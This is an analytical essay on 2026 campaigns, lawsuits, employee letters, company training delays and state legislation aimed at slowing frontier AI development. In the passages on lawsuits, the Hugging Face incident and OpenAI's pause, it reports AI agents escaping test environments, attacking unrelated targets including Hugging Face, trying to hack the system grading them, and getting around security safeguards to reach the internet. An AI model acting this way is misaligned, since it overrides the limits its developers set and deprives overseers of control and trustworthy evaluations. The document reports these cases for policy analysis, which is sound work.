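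More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the heads of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. They can all sign because the statement asks people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. One signer may take it as a reason to stop the company and another as a reason to compete with it. Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it. Those interests don't make the charges false, and the February change to Anthropic's policy is on the public record.

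*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever. The statement evidently didn't deter investors, but it was published only one day before the sale and had little time to influence them. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced the delay to its next main training run. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September and didn't mention outside pressure as the reason for the delay, so campaigners may not have influenced the decision.

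Over time, the statement could make it harder for Anthropic to recruit researchers who want to work at a careful company, if they begin to doubt that Anthropic is one. Anthropic might respond by restoring its old commitments. Or its executives might notice that critics had singled out a company with more safety commitments than some of its rivals, and conclude that a reputation for caution isn't worth maintaining.

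### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, six days before the statement, the non-profits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new frontier models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

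No law forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, in this case the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The companies' models have already escaped testing environments and attacked government websites, and more capable ones could do catastrophic harm.
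2. Creating that danger is a public nuisance.
3. A public nuisance is unlawful, so a business that creates one is competing unfairly.
4. A judge can order a business to stop competing unfairly.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing AGI or superintelligence. The other three concern deployed systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. A judge could accept the claim about hacking but reject the one about superintelligence, and the resulting order might require better containment without slowing research much.

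The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. Their argument is stronger because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that was suing the insurer Aetna. The association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy, separately from preparing its lawsuit.

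Nuisance law is a greater difficulty. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for lead in old houses, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't apply to the sale of a lawful product. Lead had already poisoned children when the paint case came to court, whereas the worst harm in the AI case hasn't happened. To make up for this, the plaintiffs cite the defendants' own statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His estimate helps show that the companies knew of a danger, but it is still a forecast.

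California judges can also decline a case under this law if it would make them decide complex economic policy that a legislature or agency could handle better. A request to order five of the world's most valuable companies to stop developing their main product seems to fit that description well. The companies can also argue that California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them keep building. Even if the plaintiffs won, appeals could last for years.

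By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. So far the suit has only drawn attention. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, then even before a verdict the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about what the companies expected their models to do.

In another lawsuit, filed in September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down. They argue that such an agreement between rivals breaks antitrust law and gives subscribers less for their money, though they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen this antitrust problem. A court order binding all the companies would avoid it, because they would be obeying a judge rather than agreeing with each other.

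Florida brought a narrower case, suing OpenAI in June over harm to children. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after this request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had stopped after one of its research models gained limited internet access, which would have been reason enough to pause. The filing may have influenced what the company told the public about the pause, but there is no evidence that it caused the pause.

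### Free advertising or a wider debate

Some critics of AI companies think that warnings about superintelligence help those companies, because an investor who hears that a product might end civilisation may conclude that it is very good. The first footnote of the 2023 pause letter cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four objected that the letter spread fear and "AI hype" about imaginary powerful minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts in an alarmed tone.

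This objection was stronger in 2023, when it was unclear how capable AI would become. Investors who have seen AI systems prove famous conjectures already know that the technology is powerful. The lawsuits also make frightening predictions riskier for AI companies. Public Citizen and its partners quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Remarks like this are poor advertising if they can help to win a court order. Company lawyers may respond by telling executives to stop discussing the dangers, which would leave the public less well informed.

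Campaigners reply that letters and marches widen the range of policies that politicians are willing to discuss, even if companies ignore them. Research partly supports this. Wasow found that non-violent protest changed what Congress talked about. But Simpson and colleagues found in experiments that radical tactics raised support for moderates while radical goals did not, so a petition for a prohibition may not make pacing look more reasonable. Those experiments measured public opinion, however, and politicians may react differently.

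Some of the best evidence for the campaigners' view comes from lawsuits they didn't bring. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, the states asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with the alleged coaching, and the states probably took it from the debate about superintelligence. Campaigners had helped to make that debate public, although AI researchers and company leaders had also been warning about self-improvement. In 2023 Blumenthal had dismissed even a six-month pause.

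## Company employees and the slowdowns of 2026

Employees of a frontier company can stop working for it, which gives them leverage that outsiders who petition, picket or sue don't have. In July 2026, more than a thousand frontier company employees publicly asked for a way to slow AI development. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training their most capable models, though only for weeks. Employees contributed to these delays, but probably less than the order of events suggests.

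### Why companies listen to their staff

Few people have ever trained a leading model, and a company that loses several of them at once can't quickly find more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of a research team resigns and that replacements take six months to become useful. If the team's output falls in proportion, the company loses

0.2 × 6 months = 1.2 months of work.

When employees quit a frontier company, the industry loses less than the company does, because they can usually join another one. Jan Leike, who helped run OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, partly over safety, and their departure mainly led to the creation of another frontier company.

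Employees also know what unreleased models can do and which safety tests a company skipped. The Hill reported in 2024 on a letter signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wrote that without effective government oversight, people like them were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public". They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

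AI may be weakening this leverage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If agents can fill in for people who resign, the company in the example loses much less than 1.2 months. But the study also found that human attention limits what the agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. For now, a senior researcher who directs many agents may be harder to replace than before, while junior engineers are probably easier to replace, and junior technical posts have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring.

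### Project Maven and the return of Altman

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

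The employee protest against Google's Pentagon contract is one of the clearest cases of staff changing a technology company's decision. But the contract was small by Google's standards, so the company lost little money by giving in, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. A year later, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described a new protest in which staff urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

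OpenAI's employees had far more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had jobs waiting for them, so the board would have lost almost all of the company's staff if it had refused. Altman was back within five days.

Many of the signers were angry that the board had barely explained its decision. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. They didn't sign to speed up AI, but the effect was to remove directors who might have slowed OpenAI down. People whose savings depend on a company's growth have a reason to use their leverage to support it, and frontier companies are worth far more now than in 2023.

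### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that some of their models had escaped during tests and got into real computer systems without permission. In the more serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026) that over 1,200 agents took part and divided up the work through message boards. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards.

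On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 867 signers gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison reports a later total of 1,324.

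The signers' only request is that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people deliberately control the pace of the most advanced automated AI research. They say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". They don't ask any company to slow down now, whereas the 2023 pause letter called for a six-month pause starting immediately. They also don't say what would have to happen before anyone used the tools, or who would decide.

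The open letter's modesty is why so many people could sign it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who would have gone further, thinks the letter says about as much as it could with so many signers. It separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and it avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown". It also does not spell out the full danger that some of the signers see. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was much blunter in a personal comment below the letter: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

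Many of the signers run the companies, including OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Amodei. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now heads a rival company. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees in 2026 wrote to Washington alongside their chief executives and asked nothing of their employers, whereas Google employees in 2018 had written to their own chief executive.

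That makes the letter weak evidence of pressure from rank-and-file employees, but it could still matter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher at Google may long have favoured a slowdown while assuming that people at OpenAI didn't. Once hundreds of people at rival companies have signed the letter, it is hard to keep assuming that or to use the excuse that no rival would agree to slow down.

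Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signers, later proposed one, a common limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed number until they were better at understanding and monitoring what AI does.

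A limit like this has the advantage of being a number. Pachocki concedes that it is difficult to compare between companies and misses progress made in later stages of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer others, partly because a company could game it. They suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text poorly, so it might stay within the limit.

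### A resignation and an essay

In early September, Anthropic published a post about temporary changes to its pace. The company wrote that many employees and some senior leaders had signed the July letter, and promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute (Fortune, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

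On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

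Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had resigned two months before his shares in the company would have become his to keep. This makes it hard to dismiss him as someone promoting the company's products, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. His warning was an insider's prediction rather than a report of specific wrongdoing. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

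The replies from inside the company may have been more damaging. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job and could go on pressing the point at work, while Coxon, after quitting, could speak more freely but no longer had a say in what Anthropic trained.

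On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that two things had changed his mind about whether investing in safety was enough. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. In six to twelve months, he feared, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The plan had three steps:

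1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted to slow down in 2023. The models were then too weak to deceive anybody or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra "year or two" before the critical point could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair explanation of why he waited, though somebody who had started building inspection methods in 2023 would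 have had them ready by 2026.

Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk, who wrote only the words in the title. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Huang sells the chips, so he would lose sales in a slowdown without gaining the safety benefits that a developer might use to reassure its customers.

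### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

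Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

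Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects the public from misuse of those models but does little to slow progress towards superintelligence, because Anthropic's researchers can still use them.

A third measure does address research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. During that time, its staff can study the new model and continue capabilities research with the previous one. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and letting an agency extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next with no human intervention or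 understanding. AI already does part of this work, so a law has to draw the line somewhere, and checking a date is much easier than judging how much a person contributed.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. This was a change from *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman took the arrival of superintelligence for granted and wanted society to set bounds on how people used it.

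### How much time the delays bought

Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in training pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters run the model with and without the delay and compare when AI reaches a given level of ability. Because many of the inputs are unknown, the results vary widely, and the median is the middle one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

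The effect is small because everything else continues. Anthropic's researchers go on testing new methods, using the best model they already have, and its chips are still available for other work. A rough calculation, which is not the forecasters' own, shows how little a late model might matter. Suppose that having the new model would make research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs

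42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of research.

If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set progress back by 42 days. Such delays therefore matter more as AI does more of the research, which is a reason to practise them early.

Waiting periods do better because they apply to each new AI model, so small delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

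| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
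| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The period of very fast self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Only the last of these comes near the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. Gould and Bostock make this point about his proposals. The delayed training run alone provides less than 1% of one year. Lifland's figure for the 60–90-day wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, a company could weaken such a rule by arguing that its latest model wasn't different enough to count.

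The estimates all come from forecasters in one circle, most of whom used the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimates also leave out some of what Anthropic did. The figure of two to three days covers only the late training run, but moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models should also slow those teams down. Better security could also give people more time by making it harder for rivals to catch up through theft.

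In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is judging the delay by how far it sets Anthropic back in the race, and Lifland by how much the world gains. Both can be right. The problem with slowing down alone is that the company gives up perhaps a third or half of its lead and superintelligence arrives only a few days later.

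### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents best explain OpenAI's behaviour. It stopped training after a model reached the internet, changed its training so that models have no live internet access, and then started again. It would probably have done the same even if no employee had signed anything. Amodei says that incidents changed his beliefs too, but that the November delay didn't follow an incident or a credible concern about one.

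Another discovery may have contributed to that delay. According to Nolan, rumours spread that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has a strong reason to protect it from theft before training a better one. Amodei gave security as one of the two purposes of the delay, but didn't connect it with cryptography.

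The best evidence that employees mattered is Anthropic's September post, which cites their letter and promises to act on it. Amodei's essay followed within two weeks and took its main phrase from the letter. No frontier company's statements have reflected a march or petition so clearly. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, so he already agreed with it. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter came out, Anthropic had also called for a slowdown or temporary pause across the industry, a call noted in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The letter more likely made an existing position safer to act on, by showing how many people at rival companies shared it.

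Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay appeared. The promise to say more about pacing was made before the resignation, so Anthropic was already planning some kind of statement. Coxon may have led Anthropic to publish it sooner or go further, but he probably had a larger effect on the public and on politicians such as Sanders.

Fear of regulation is harder to assess. In June the US government had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, by Parekh's count, so both companies knew that officials could stop them. By November more politicians were calling for restrictions. A company in that position may prefer to adopt mild limits itself before others impose stricter ones. But Trump had rejected a slowdown and settled for the voluntary White House accord, so companies had little to fear from Washington in the short run. Amodei also asked for more regulation than he needed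 to if his only aim was to avoid it. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

Fudan University points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A company that looks responsible may attract investors as well as recruits. When Anthropic announced its training delay, its shares rose by about 7%, adding roughly $100 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company. In a later newsletter, Parekh (2026) notes that the shares had dipped below the offering price the week before.

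The rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't mean that it delayed training to please investors. If it had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would have announced the delay before trading began on 19 November, not eleven days afterwards. The rise could also reflect the rumours about encryption, since investors might value a company more if they thought its models could do such things. Executives often cite competition as a reason not to slow down, but judging by the share price, shareholders seemed untroubled by a six-week delay. They might react differently to a delay of six months.

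Altman may have given up more. 凤凰网 reported that he told Fortune in September that OpenAI might not go ahead with its own share offering in 2026, given the state of AI safety. An offering would have raised a great deal of money and let employees sell shares. But companies postpone offerings for many reasons, and citing safety makes a company look better than citing most of the others.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

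In the November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That promise to stop used to be more binding. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while less careful developers carried on. Nine months later it held back a training run alone because its security and alignment weren't yet good enough, which is roughly what the old policy would have required.

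Others could have relied on a published commitment, because an employee or a rival could have pointed to its conditions and asked whether Anthropic had met them. Under the present arrangement, Anthropic decides when its standards are too low, how long to wait and whether to tell anyone, which is what Adler meant by ad hoc decisions. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model needs to know what Anthropic will do next spring, and it can learn very little about that from a delay last November.

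Some people doubt that the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the company doesn't publish its schedule. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible given what Coxon gave up to speak. Employees' ability to speak out is also an underrated form of leverage, since executives who know that a hundred colleagues could contradict them have to be more careful about what they announce. Embedded evaluators could check the company's claims more reliably, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

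Other critics accept that the delay is real but find it far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the first essay to a proposal that a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon should slow from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes as if the right choices over a year or two could make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

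Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei had conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field as well as spreading good practices. Mowshowitz replies that spreading the industry's best practices isn't worth the extra speed if those practices are still inadequate, especially since Anthropic could set an example from second place.

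Another of StanislavKrym's readers defended Amodei with some rough odds. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Then stopping alone looks like a mistake, because it exchanges 80% for 60%. But Anthropic can't be sure of coming first if it continues. If its chance of winning is one in three (an invented figure), the overall chance of a good outcome is

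⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60% ≈ 67%.

By staying in, Anthropic then improves the odds by 7 percentage points, not 20. If its departure would let the others slow down enough to raise their own chance from 60% to 70%, it should leave. An engineer deciding whether to work at the most careful company faces the same calculation on a smaller scale, and must also guess at the numbers.

Employees who want a delay of more than a few days could ask their own companies for one. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and concludes that most legislation would come too late. Jurkovic considers pressing the companies directly for a pause, or for much more aggressive pacing, one of the most promising things people without technical skills can do in the next six to twelve months. Staff can help by giving outside assessors access and time.

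They could also follow the example of the 2023 letter that brought back Altman, and threaten to leave unless their company restored a promise to pause under stated conditions. The signers of that letter had other jobs to go to, which gave them leverage over the board. Anthropic's researchers could go to OpenAI or Google, but the same work would continue there. For the threat to slow AI down, people at several companies would have to make it together, and they could start with the 867 people who signed the July letter.

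## Voters, lawmakers and the money spent on AI politics

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter addressed it to the US government, which can bind every frontier company at once. American legislators have been writing AI safety bills since 2024. Those that became law require companies to disclose more about the dangers of their models, but none requires a company to slow down.

### State laws in California and New York

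The state bill that could have slowed AI development the most, California's SB 1047, never took effect. Introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a plan for avoiding "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer couldn't have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing.

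That last rule could have slowed AI development, because a company would have had to stop using a risky model for its own research. But the company itself would have judged the risk first, with auditors and the state's attorney general checking afterwards.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support, and more than a hundred employees of frontier companies asked Newsom to sign it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that it was too narrow, because it ignored smaller models that might be just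 as dangerous. Polls by the bill's supporters found large majorities of Californians in favour, but there is no sign that constituents had much effect on Newsom's decision.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires frontier companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's limits on using risky models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits.

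SB 53 has almost no direct effect on the pace of AI development. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The reporting rule also has a large gap, because losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, although another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might have covered it.

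New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. That version prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In December more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition, cut the largest fine to $3 million and bring most of the text into line with California's. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added a small office to oversee the companies.

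Legislators in both states voted for a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and the governor of each state removed that power. A company that wants to weaken a state bill has to persuade only the governor, while the bill's supporters also have to persuade a majority in both houses.

### The 99–1 vote

A congressional ban on state AI laws in 2025 might have blocked both laws. Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban, passed the House of Representatives by a single vote in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband, so states would have had to give up some of that money to regulate AI.

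Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. Many musicians live in her state, which has a law against using AI to imitate their voices. In late June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban on state AI laws, with exceptions for laws like Tennessee's, but she backed out about a day later and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. A few days earlier, the ban had a good chance of passing. Once it was certain to lose, lawmakers had nothing to gain by going on record for an unpopular measure, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

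Blackburn is one of the best examples of a politician changing position under pressure, though most of the known pressure came from organised groups. Seventeen Republican governors, forty state attorneys general, children's charities and the music industry had objected to a ban on state AI laws. Bannon urged his podcast audience to call their senators, but nobody has published a count of the calls, so their effect is unknown. The vote didn't slow AI development, but it left state legislatures free to try, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

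In December 2025, Trump again tried to block state AI laws, ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

### Two networks of donors

AI companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections. They mostly use super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a candidate as long as they don't coordinate with the campaign. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

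Leading the Future wants light rules and one national law that overrides state laws. It says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's super PACs also aim to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

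Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on state laws. If he is right, Anthropic's support for fairly mild laws helped provoke a $100 million campaign against stronger ones. Anthropic's opponents might have organised anyway, since Andreessen's firm had already fought SB 1047.

By late June, groups that favour stronger AI rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favour looser ones. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build AI or invest in it. Neither side campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and voters who wanted one had no group of comparable size to support them.

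### Alex Bores's primary

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran for Congress in 2026 in a Manhattan district so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary effectively wins the seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how Bores warned that such spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI, and how groups partly funded by Anthropic then stepped in to help him.

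Groups supporting Bores spent far more than groups opposing him. Rogelberg counts $19 million from groups that favour stronger rules, while Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone. The difference may include the $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of their total spending on primaries.

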